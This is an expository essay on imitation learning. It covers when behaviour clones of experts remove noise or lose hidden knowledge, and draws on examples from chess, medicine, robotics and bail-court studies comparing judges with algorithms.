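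Different language models can make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but the repeated wrong answers show that the errors weren't independent.

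### Programs that outplay their teachers

A behavior clone can reproduce the experts' inconsistency or act like a majority vote, depending on how it chooses actions. Suppose a clone gives treatment a probability of 0.7 because doctors treated 70 percent of such patients. It can choose at random with that probability, which reproduces the doctors' inconsistency, or always take the more probable action, which follows their majority. Engineers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the clone samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable action.

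In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in chess. They trained programs to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a chess website, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near 0, the programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around the 1500 level. The programs had no information about which moves were good except the games and their results.

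Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program can't beat its best teacher when it samples at a temperature of 1, provided that each teacher is equally likely to have supplied the decision in any given case. The program's average result is then the average of its teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. A low temperature can help if the teachers make different mistakes. It can even combine the skills of experts who are each good at one kind of case and guess at the others, because the guesses are spread over many moves while the right answers fall on the same one.

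Most of the improvement in chess came from a small share of positions. Low temperature raised the program's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so there was less random error to remove. They found less variety in positions that occurred often enough to measure, though they couldn't check most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. They also say their results show only that a program can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond any human expert. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues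 (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from two other ways of surpassing the teachers, skill selection and skill generalization, which they study with simulated experts.

For the emergency doctor, low temperature would correct the kind of slips that the noisily rational choice rule describes. With β = 10 and c = 0.1, she treats 88 percent of patients at a probability of 0.30, and a clone that always takes the most probable action treats them all. But if 70 percent of doctors misread a warning sign and wrongly send patients home, a clone that samples its actions makes this mistake with 70 percent of such patients, while one that always takes the most probable action makes it with all of them.

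### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about medical cases, and therefore about language models' answers to medical questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a model's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variance in their judgments, so removing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would change little.

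The graders disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where a separate group of physicians had marked the question as missing information or unclearly worded. They disagreed in 13.4 percent of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, and in 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. More complete questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3 percent of its variation.

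Engineers often combine several experts' answers into one label by majority vote. This wouldn't work for most of the HealthBench cases on which physicians disagreed, because 94 percent of all cases had exactly two graders. With more graders, a vote can produce a label, but it discards how much the experts disagreed. If six of ten doctors would treat one patient and all ten would treat another, both patients get the label "treat", and a clone trained on these labels learns to be equally certain about both. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority labels hide how difficult a case is, and that models trained on them inherit a bias against minority views.

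The alternative is to train on the share of experts who chose each answer, called a soft label. For the first patient, the clone learns a probability of 0.6, while the majority label would push it toward 1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) measured how far models' predictions were from the spread of people's answers, with 0 as a perfect match. Models trained on soft labels scored 0.36, and those trained on majority labels scored 0.57.

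Soft labels can also help a model choose the most common answer. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels raised accuracy on ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond the gain from correcting the majority labels. Accuracy here means agreement with the most common answer, which can still be wrong. A test that uses only majority labels can also penalize a model for reporting disagreement correctly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a question on which people split 62, 25 and 13 percent. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.62 looks underconfident by the usual measure.

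A soft label of 0.6 is the share of doctors who chose to treat, not the patient's probability of having a heart attack. Suppose ten doctors all correctly put that probability at 0.20. Six consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.1) and treat, while four consider it 2.3 times as bad (c = 0.3) and don't. Nobody has made a mistake, so a policy that follows the majority removes no noise and only copies the priorities of the six. Ten doctors with the same priorities could produce the same split through random errors, and then following the majority would be an improvement. The same ambiguity arises when people compare two answers from a language model and disagree about which is better.

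*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity rather than error. This may not hold in medicine, because in the HealthBench results physicians did not disagree more when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the disagreement was random because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

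*Who Said What* (2017) reports that two experts labeling the same image agreed 55.4 percent of the time, while an expert who saw the same image again later agreed with her earlier label 70.7 percent of the time. Experts contradicted themselves about two thirds as often as they contradicted each other, which suggests a lot of random variation but also lasting differences between people. Modeling each expert separately gave better results than training on either the consensus or the spread of labels, but it requires a record of who made each decision.

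## What is lost when the expert saw something the record leaves out?

When a doctor treats one patient and sends home another with the same chart, she may be inconsistent, or she may have seen something that isn't in the chart. A model trained to predict her decisions from charts smooths out the difference in either case. It can do better than she does if she was inconsistent, but if she saw something, the model loses that information.

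Suppose 100 patients have identical charts and 40 of them are having a heart attack. The doctor can tell which 40 by looking at them, perhaps because they are pale, but nobody writes that down. She correctly treats those 40 and sends the other 60 home.

A behavior clone gets 100 rows that are identical except that 40 are marked "treated", so it learns to treat such patients with probability 0.40. If it samples from that probability, it treats about 40 patients, as the expert does, but picks them at random. On average it treats 16 of the 40 who are ill and 24 of the 60 who aren't, which makes 24 misses and 24 false alarms. If it always takes the expert's most frequent action, it treats nobody and misses all 40. With a million such patients in the record, the clone would estimate the 0.40 more precisely but make mistakes at the same rate.

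If the doctor considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.1), the losses are:

| Who decides | False alarms | Misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clone that samples | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A clone that takes her most frequent action | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| A policy that treats everyone | 60 | 0 | 6 |

A policy that has only the chart should treat everyone, because each patient's probability is 0.40 and the expert's threshold is 0.1. It makes more errors than either clone, but all of them are the less serious kind. Cloning can't find this policy because the expert never followed it. An observer couldn't work it out from her decisions either, because every case was clear to her and c can't be inferred from clear cases. An observer who wrongly believed she had only the chart would see her treat fewer than half of the patients at 0.40 and conclude from the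 noisily rational rule that c is above 0.4.

More generally, let x be what the record contains and u what only the expert saw. With unlimited data, a clone learns

π(a | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · π_E(a | x, u),

the average of her policy π_E over everything that u might have been. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) warns that such a copy may imitate badly if the expert acts very differently in situations that the learner can't tell apart. If she would do the same whatever u was, the average equals her own policy and the copy loses nothing.

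### When a copy can still match the expert's results

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when a learner can match an expert's results despite having different information. They start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. The analyst must draw this diagram from knowledge of the field.

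Drone footage of highway traffic shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind uses to decide whether to accelerate. In a simplified version of this example, the right action depends on both the light and the traffic, and can't be predicted better than chance from the traffic alone. The driver always chooses correctly, but a clone that exactly matches how often he takes each action in each filmed situation is right only half the time.

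To check whether imitation is possible, the analyst first deletes the arrows that lead out of the action. This removes the action's own effect, so any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must come from something else, such as a shared cause. The analyst then looks for a set of recorded variables that blocks every remaining connection once their values are fixed. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion. For the 100 patients, a connection runs from the doctor's decision back to the patient's appearance, then to the heart attack and the outcome. The chart doesn't block this connection, because among patients with identical charts, the ones she treated were all ill.

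Suppose a set z does pass. The distribution of the expert's results y is

P(y) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_a P(a | z) · P(y | a, z).

If a copy chooses its actions from P(a | z), its results follow the same formula, except that the last factor becomes the probability of y when someone sets the action to a without the expert's reasons. The criterion guarantees that these two probabilities are equal, so the copy's results have the same distribution as the expert's, even though no one has measured the results. Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no set passes the criterion, no policy computed from the record is guaranteed to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram.

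Ordinary cloning passes the test if the learner has every input the expert used and no hidden factor affects both her action and other variables. It can also pass if she used an input the learner lacks, as long as that input doesn't affect the results. For example, if the doctor chose patients by shirt color, which the record omits, a clone that treated the same share of patients at random would do just as well.

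The record may also contain the missing information in another form. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which the cameras on a self-driving car don't record. In the example, the traffic in front, behind and to the side together determines whether a horn sounds. A car with cameras facing all these ways can infer when the driver would have heard a horn and match him perfectly. Without the side camera, it is right half the time, whatever policy it follows.

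Adding an input can make a copy worse. In another version of the highway example, the tail light doesn't affect the result directly, and the footage also shows whether a car on the left brakes. That car reacts to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained a copy on the front car's speed alone, the distribution of its results differed from the expert's by 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. When they added the left car's braking as an input, the difference was 0.2937. If the left car brakes while the light is off, the weather is probably the reason. Among cases where it brakes, the expert's action is therefore correlated with the weather, because he reacts to the light. The copy doesn't have the light as an input, so its actions don't have this correlation.

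The recorded data sometimes make it possible to match the expert's performance even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. In one example, an expert who reacts to something hidden succeeds 82 percent of the time, and so does a policy that always takes the same action.

When an expert makes several decisions in a row, a copy can sometimes get an early one wrong without affecting the result. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last one. An earlier decision automatically meets the criterion if the copy's later decisions remove its effect on the result. For example, the copy might order the wrong first test and then base treatment on a second test that makes the first irrelevant.

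### A failure that training does not reveal

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied this criterion to simulated robots that make a thousand or more decisions per attempt. In one task, the expert steers a four-legged robot through a maze and knows which way it is facing. The learner gets a compass reading instead, which the wind disturbs. A gust can push the compass east and also make the expert turn right, so a clone learns to turn right when the compass points east. When the researchers changed the wind, the clone steered the robot into walls.

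The criterion excludes the compass. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal after the change. In the humanoid tasks, the disturbance is an earth tremor and the misleading input is a vibration sensor.

| Task | Expert | Clone with all inputs | Clone without the misleading input | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 88% | 0% | 78% | 91% |
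| Four-legged robot, large maze | 56% | 0% | 40% | 59% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 34% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

The methods in the last column also involve practice in the simulator. On the hardest task, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences are too small to mean much. On the other tasks, removing one input made a large difference.

Before the wind changed, policies that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better, because the compass helped predict the expert's decisions. Tagor and colleagues conclude that tests under the training conditions can't detect the problem. The remedy requires knowing the causal diagram, which is easier in a simulator the researchers built than in an emergency department.

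### Context the expert saw and disturbances that nobody saw

The learner should try to recover what the expert saw, such as the patient's appearance, because her good decisions depended on it. It should ignore disturbances that neither of them saw, such as the wind, because these did not inform her judgment.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline tickets to illustrate confounders that the expert observes and confounders that she doesn't. A pricing expert sets a profit margin using seasonal patterns and events that the dataset omits. Operating costs, which she doesn't know at that point, then raise or lower the actual price. A model that imitates her should learn how she responds to demand, without attributing to her the price changes caused by costs.

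Such disturbances don't simply average out, because they can affect both the situation and the recorded action. Suppose a pump delivers a drug that lowers blood pressure. The doctor sets it to 18 units an hour when a patient's pressure is low and 22 when it is high. A technician recalibrates the pump every morning, and it then delivers 6 units an hour too many on half of the days and 6 too few on the others. The record contains the delivered dose.

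Pressure tends to fall when the pump runs fast, so suppose 70 percent of low readings and 30 percent of high readings come from fast days. The average delivered dose is then 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 12 = 20.4 units when pressure is low and 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 16 = 19.6 units when it is high. A clone learns to give more to patients with low pressure, although she gives them less on both fast days and other days.

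### How earlier history can remove a disturbance

Yesterday's readings offer a way out, because they have nothing to do with today's pump error. Suppose half of the patients had low pressure yesterday and half had high pressure:

| Pressure yesterday | Share with low pressure today | Average dose delivered today |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 18.8 |
| High | 20% | 21.2 |

Within each group, the pump runs fast as often as slow, so the errors cancel and the average delivered dose equals the average dose the doctor set. If she sets L for low pressure and H for high pressure, then 0.8L + 0.2H = 18.8 and 0.2L + 0.8H = 21.2. The solution is L = 18 and H = 22, which is her actual rule.

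Economists call yesterday's pressure an instrument. It helps predict today's pressure, has no connection with today's disturbance, and affects today's dose only through today's pressure. Shao and colleagues use everything recorded up to k steps earlier as the instrument, and look for a policy π that satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

Here a_t is the recorded action, h_t is the history at time t, and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps earlier. Among cases with the same h_{t−k}, the policy's actions must match the recorded ones on average. To find such a policy, the algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent events from the earlier history, then trains the policy on the generated histories.

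The policy uses the full history, which may contain clues to the context the expert saw. For example, recent ticket prices might indicate high demand. But the policy can only learn the average of what she would do given that history. The loss remains where the history has no clues, as with the 100 patients.

The method assumes that disturbances k steps apart are independent, as the pump's errors are on different days, and that the disturbance adds to the action, as when the pump delivers 6 units too many whatever the setting. Someone has to supply k, or an upper limit for it, and the data generally can't confirm the choice. If k is too small, the earlier history is still connected to the disturbance, and if k is very large, that history predicts little about the present.

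For an expert who always acts the same way on the same information, Shao and colleagues prove that the imitation gap, the difference in expected total reward between the expert and the copy, is at most

T² (κεν + 2δ).

T is the number of decisions, and ε is how far the learned policy is from satisfying the equation above. The value of ν grows as the instrument weakens and as k increases. The constant κ describes how sensitive the disturbance's distribution is to small shifts, and δ measures how poorly the history reveals what the expert saw. More data can reduce ε but not δ. Because of the T², doubling the number of decisions quadruples the limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a limit of T²ε for the special case in which nothing is hidden, so errors can accumulate over a series of decisions even with a complete record.

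Shao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the ticket example and on three simulated robots. The robots had to run at a varying target speed that only the expert could see, while noise disturbed their states and actions. Each learner had 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. Cloning, with or without access to the history, did little better than random actions in the ticket example. A method that used an instrument but ignored the expert's context did better, and the method that handled both did best.

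The method's advantage shrank as k grew. In the ticket example, demand changed about every 30 steps, and with k = 20 the method did about as well as the one that ignored context. Shao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit every field, especially healthcare, where disturbances typically don't just add to the action. A real patient's response to the pump would probably be more complicated than in the example.

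### When a clone takes its own actions as evidence

The doctor made one decision for each of the 100 patients, so nothing later could reveal what she had seen. Over a longer series of decisions, the learner may be able to work it out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden context that stays the same throughout the series.

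Suppose the doctor knows from talking to a patient which of five drugs suits him, and nobody records the conversation. At the first visit, a clone has to guess and prescribes drug A. At the second, the chart shows that the patient is taking drug A and that it isn't working. In the training record, most patients on drug A were people it suited, because the doctor had chosen it for them. So the clone treats its own guess as evidence that drug A is right, and prescribes it again.

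Swamy and colleagues analyze a game with the same structure. One of five levers is correct, and only the expert knows which. In one version, she pulls the correct lever 80 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is wrong 30 percent of the time.

A learner that pulls the first lever at random and gets a negative signal should lower its probability that this lever is correct from 0.20 to

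0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.10.

A clone also counts the pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it. It arrives at

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.63.

If the clone pulls the same lever and gets a second negative signal, the probability it assigns to that lever rises to 0.92. This happens because the pull is counted as stronger evidence for the lever than the signal is against it, so the probability rises with every failure.

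In this version of the game, the clone kept pulling the lever it chose first and was right about one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert. With other error rates, cloning sometimes worked, but a slight change in either rate could make it fail. Cloning worked in more cases when the expert made more mistakes, because her choice of lever was then weaker evidence. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern in driving, where clones kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

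A learner can avoid this by acting for itself during training and learning from the consequences, either in a simulator or with an expert who says what she would have done in each situation the learner reaches. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of such a learner depends only on the errors that remain in the long run. Their upper limit on a clone's shortfall adds up all the errors from the start, and in some problems early mistakes do keep a clone permanently below the expert. The learner can catch up if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable, which they are not if the first wrong drug kills the patient.

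In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A clone, trained to copy the expert's recorded actions, performed worse when it was also given the last five steps of history, even though that history contained useful information about the target. A learner that practiced with the expert's corrections had no such sharp drop.

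### What each remedy needs

Someone who suspects that a record leaves out important context has four main options:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Record more | Knowledge of what the expert uses, and a way to measure it |
| Infer the context | Several decisions with related context, and a way to deal with disturbances and the copy's own actions |
| Restrict what the demonstrator sees | New demonstrations from people who can still do the task with less information |
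| Practice in the environment | A simulator or an available expert, and mistakes that the learner can recover from |

Only recording more information could let a copy match the doctor's perfect results with the 100 patients. A photograph of each patient might be enough. But someone would first have to test whether the unexplained part of her decisions contains any knowledge, and then realize that she uses the patients' appearance. Having the doctor correct the copy as it practices wouldn't help, because she would still treat 40 percent of patients with that chart.

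Another remedy would be to have the doctor decide from the chart alone. She would then put each patient's probability at 0.40 and treat them all. A clone could learn this easily, and its loss would fall to 6. The hospital would have to collect these decisions on written cases, since a doctor can't be expected to ignore how ill the patient in front of her looks.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tried a similar restriction on people controlling a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. Some could see everything, while others saw video with the shape of the hole masked. The record kept the full video in both cases, so the learner had more information than the "blindfolded" demonstrators. People who saw the shape could turn the peg straight to the right angle. Those who didn't had to try different positions until the peg went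 in, and this searching also works for shapes that aren't in the record.

In one experiment, the researchers trained clones on a square and a star, then tested them on a plus sign and an ellipse. They also tried adding visual noise instead of masking the hole:

| What the demonstrators saw | Their own success rate | Clone's success, plus sign | Clone's success, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 17% |
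| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |

The results were similar in maze games. Clones of blindfolded players, who saw only their immediate surroundings, did better in new mazes than the ordinary clone. Because blindfolded players took more steps, the researchers gave the ordinary clone extra demonstrations to match the total number of steps, but it still did poorly in new mazes.

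Zisselman and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the clone falls short in new tasks. One term is proportional to √(I/m), where I is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and m is the number of tasks in the record, so halving that knowledge reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. But the limit also includes the demonstrator's own mistakes, which grow if the blindfold hides too much. The right blindfold differs from task to task, and they leave open how to find it.

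### Choosing a less informed expert

Roboticists often create this problem deliberately. They train a "teacher" program in a simulator, where it has the exact position of every object, and then train a "student" program to imitate it using only camera images. The privileged information makes the teacher easier to train, but the student may be unable to imitate actions that depend on it.

Since the teacher is a program, engineers can change it. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher to behave in ways that a student with fewer observations can imitate. *Racing the Clock* (2026) varies the information available to the teacher when it searches a building for an object. One teacher plans a route straight to the object, while another searches room by room. Engineers can also give the student more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*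 (2026) gives it a memory of past observations and a plan made from the initial scene.

Copying a privileged teacher isn't always worthwhile. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and Singh, 2025) compared it with letting the student learn by trial and error without privileged information. In simulated walking and running tasks, the better method depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. Training the teacher with extra motor noise, rather than for the exact conditions of use, also sometimes produced a better student.

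Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, found a similar effect in a simulated clinic that assigns arriving patients to physicians. Their experts were optimization programs. One had full information, including which patients would arrive later, and another planned for several possible futures. Policies that imitated the second consistently did better, because its decisions made sense without knowing who would arrive next. Letting the learner practice and ask the expert for corrections helped mainly when the expert had full information.

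## Is the unexplained part of expert behavior noise or knowledge?

Recording more context is worthwhile only if the expert knew something the record lacks. The doctor who treated 40 of 100 patients with identical charts could see which 40 were ill, but the database would look the same if she had been tired and picked them at random. Engineers should remove the variation from the model that imitates her if it came from fatigue, but if she saw something, they should find out what it was.

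The patients' outcomes could answer the question. If the 40 she treated were ill more often than the 60 she sent home, her choices reflected some knowledge. Calculating the lens model's term for unmodeled knowledge also requires knowing the truth about each case. But an expert's decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Economists have studied this problem closely in bail courts.

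### Bail decisions in New York

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, judges must base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In New York State, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. (The figures here are from the working paper. The article came out in 2018.)

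The researchers trained two models on the same information about each defendant, mainly his age, current charge and criminal record. One predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and it learned from the defendants whom judges had released. The other, which the researchers call the "predicted judge", predicts whether a judge will release him. It is a behavior clone of the city's judges and uses no data on whether defendants came back to court.

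The first model's predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for the riskiest defendants. It predicted a 62.6 percent chance of failing to appear for the riskiest 1 percent, yet judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear, which suggests that the judges weren't good at identifying which of these defendants were safer than they looked on paper.

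This doesn't prove the judges made mistakes. A judge who hates to jail people might knowingly release someone with a 56 percent risk, as long as the people she does jail are riskier. To check, we would need to know how risky the jailed defendants were.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the expert's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

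The assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records can be badly wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges can see gang tattoos, which the record omits, and never release a young defendant who has one. Every young defendant with a known outcome then has no tattoo. If tattoos predict trouble, a model trained on these defendants would underestimate the risk of releasing the young defendants who were jailed.

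Kleinberg and colleagues get around this by comparing lenient and strict judges. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Fourteen of the lenient judge's 90 fail to appear. The algorithm then "jails" the 10 of those 90 with the highest predicted risk. If 5 of those 10 had failed to appear, 80 released defendants remain, 9 of whom failed to appear. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 failed to appear, the algorithm chose better than she did. Every outcome used in this calculation is known. The method is called contraction because it shrinks the group of released defendants. Himabindu Lakkaraju, one of the researchers, led a separate paper on it.

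In the real data, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The stricter group could have made all of its additional detentions among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only 33.2 percent came from there. These judges were jailing people with low predicted risk while releasing people with high predicted risk, which a reluctance to jail can't explain.

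The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, where a judge's leniency appeared unrelated to the recorded characteristics of her cases.

It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the record. If the lenient judges jailed everyone with a tattoo and the strict ones didn't notice tattoos, the defendants released by the lenient judges would be safer than their records suggest, and the algorithm's results would look better than they should. The researchers tested for this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges. Its predictions were about right for defendants released by stricter judges, so the lenient judges did not seem to be better at using unrecorded information.

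Contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues guessed those people's missing outcomes from similar defendants. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the share of defendants jailed from 26.4 to 15.4 percent without more failures to appear. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear, the gains fell to about 14 percent fewer failures to appear or 19 percent fewer people in jail.

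### The predicted judge against the real ones

The same method shows whether the judges' unexplained decisions helped. Kleinberg and colleagues again started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, but jailed those the predicted judge was most likely to jail. The table compares this with the decisions of the second most lenient group of judges.

| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Additional detention needed to reduce failures by 9.9% | Reduction in failures from 6.6 points more detention |
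|---|---|---|
| The real judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The predicted judge | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| The algorithm that predicts defendants' behavior | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The predicted judge outperformed the real judges, who saw each defendant in court and so had more information. A model of many judges might do better simply because it averages their opinions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the real judges. In a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies, the predicted judge again did better than the real judges.

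The researchers conclude that "the unobservables create noise, not signal," and that judges respond to this noise as if it were signal. Whatever made a judge depart from her usual pattern, perhaps her mood or the defendant's appearance, made her predictions worse on balance.

The comparison can't show that much, because a judge can know something useful and still do worse than a model of her own decisions. Suppose she must jail 100 of 200 defendants. Half of the 200 have bad records, and 40 of those would fail to appear. The other half have good records, and 10 of those would fail to appear. She jails 60 with bad records and 40 with good ones.

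If she picked at random within each half, she would prevent 24 + 4 = 28 failures. Suppose she has some insight into people and prevents 30 + 6 = 36. The model learns only that she tends to jail people with bad records, so it jails all 100 of them and prevents 40. Her insight raises the number of failures she prevents by 8, but giving too little weight to the records lowers it by 12.

If the jail had room for only 60 people, ignoring her insight would lead to more failures. The best choice would be the 60 people with bad records whom she picked, which would prevent 30 failures. The model could do no better than pick 60 people at random from everyone with a bad record, which would prevent 24. The New York result therefore shows that noise outweighed knowledge in the judges' unexplained decisions, but not that they had no knowledge.

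### Decisions that serve another goal

Some unexplained decisions may reflect goals other than reducing risk, rather than noise or knowledge about risk. A judge might release a defendant because he looks after small children, although she knows he may not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other goals that judges might have, but they had no data on jobs or families. They found that an algorithm trained only on failures to appear would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1 percent, and that they could constrain it to jail no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants with almost no loss of accuracy.

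They argue from a 1981 Philadelphia experiment that such hidden goals are not the main explanation. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions moved toward the guidelines. Judges already serving their own goals well would have had no reason to change.

But a recommendation can change decisions without correcting a mistake. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm had recommended it. If so, the Philadelphia judges may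 have followed the guidelines to protect themselves rather than because they had learned something.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The New York comparison pools many judges, so the average could hide a few very good ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges separately in a large mid-Atlantic city where each judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. The paper measures defendant misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

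Each judge's misconduct rate is compared with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, the two rates are equal. Any difference comes from how well she chooses whom to release.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. In an invented example, 75 percent of all defendants have a risk score below some cutoff. Judges who release 80 percent of this group see misconduct in 10 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 11 percent. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see 12 percent, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the algorithm when it releases 75 percent of all defendants. A judge who releases 75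 percent of defendants but sees misconduct in 14 percent of them does worse than the algorithm. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, though the results were similar when the researchers extrapolated in other ways.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues still reported the 90 percent figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

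They also repeated the predicted-judge test, which compares judges with a model that predicts their decisions from the recorded information. The low-skill judges did worse than the model, as in New York. The high-skill judges clearly did better, so the unexplained part of their decisions contained knowledge.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the recorded information in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. Demographics, politics and years of experience didn't distinguish the two groups either, although high-skill judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. After hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in their results.

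In a survey, the high-skill judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the low-skill judges said they put more on demographic factors such as race. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may not know or admit what influences them. But it gives a court some idea of what to add to its records.

### When neither the judge's values nor her information is known

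These studies assume that judges have particular goals. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that if we know neither a judge's preferences nor what she saw, we can't tell from her decisions whether she made mistakes without further assumptions. If every characteristic of a defendant can affect how much she wants to release him, or if we place no limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released, some combination of preferences and private information makes any pattern of decisions look sensible.

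Two assumptions are enough to make mistakes detectable. The first is that some of a defendant's characteristics matter to the judge only because they help her predict risk. For example, we might allow that she treats defendants of different races differently, but assume that she cares about earlier failures to appear only as a sign of future ones. The second is a limit on how the jailed defendants could have behaved if released, which we can get from other judges' decisions.

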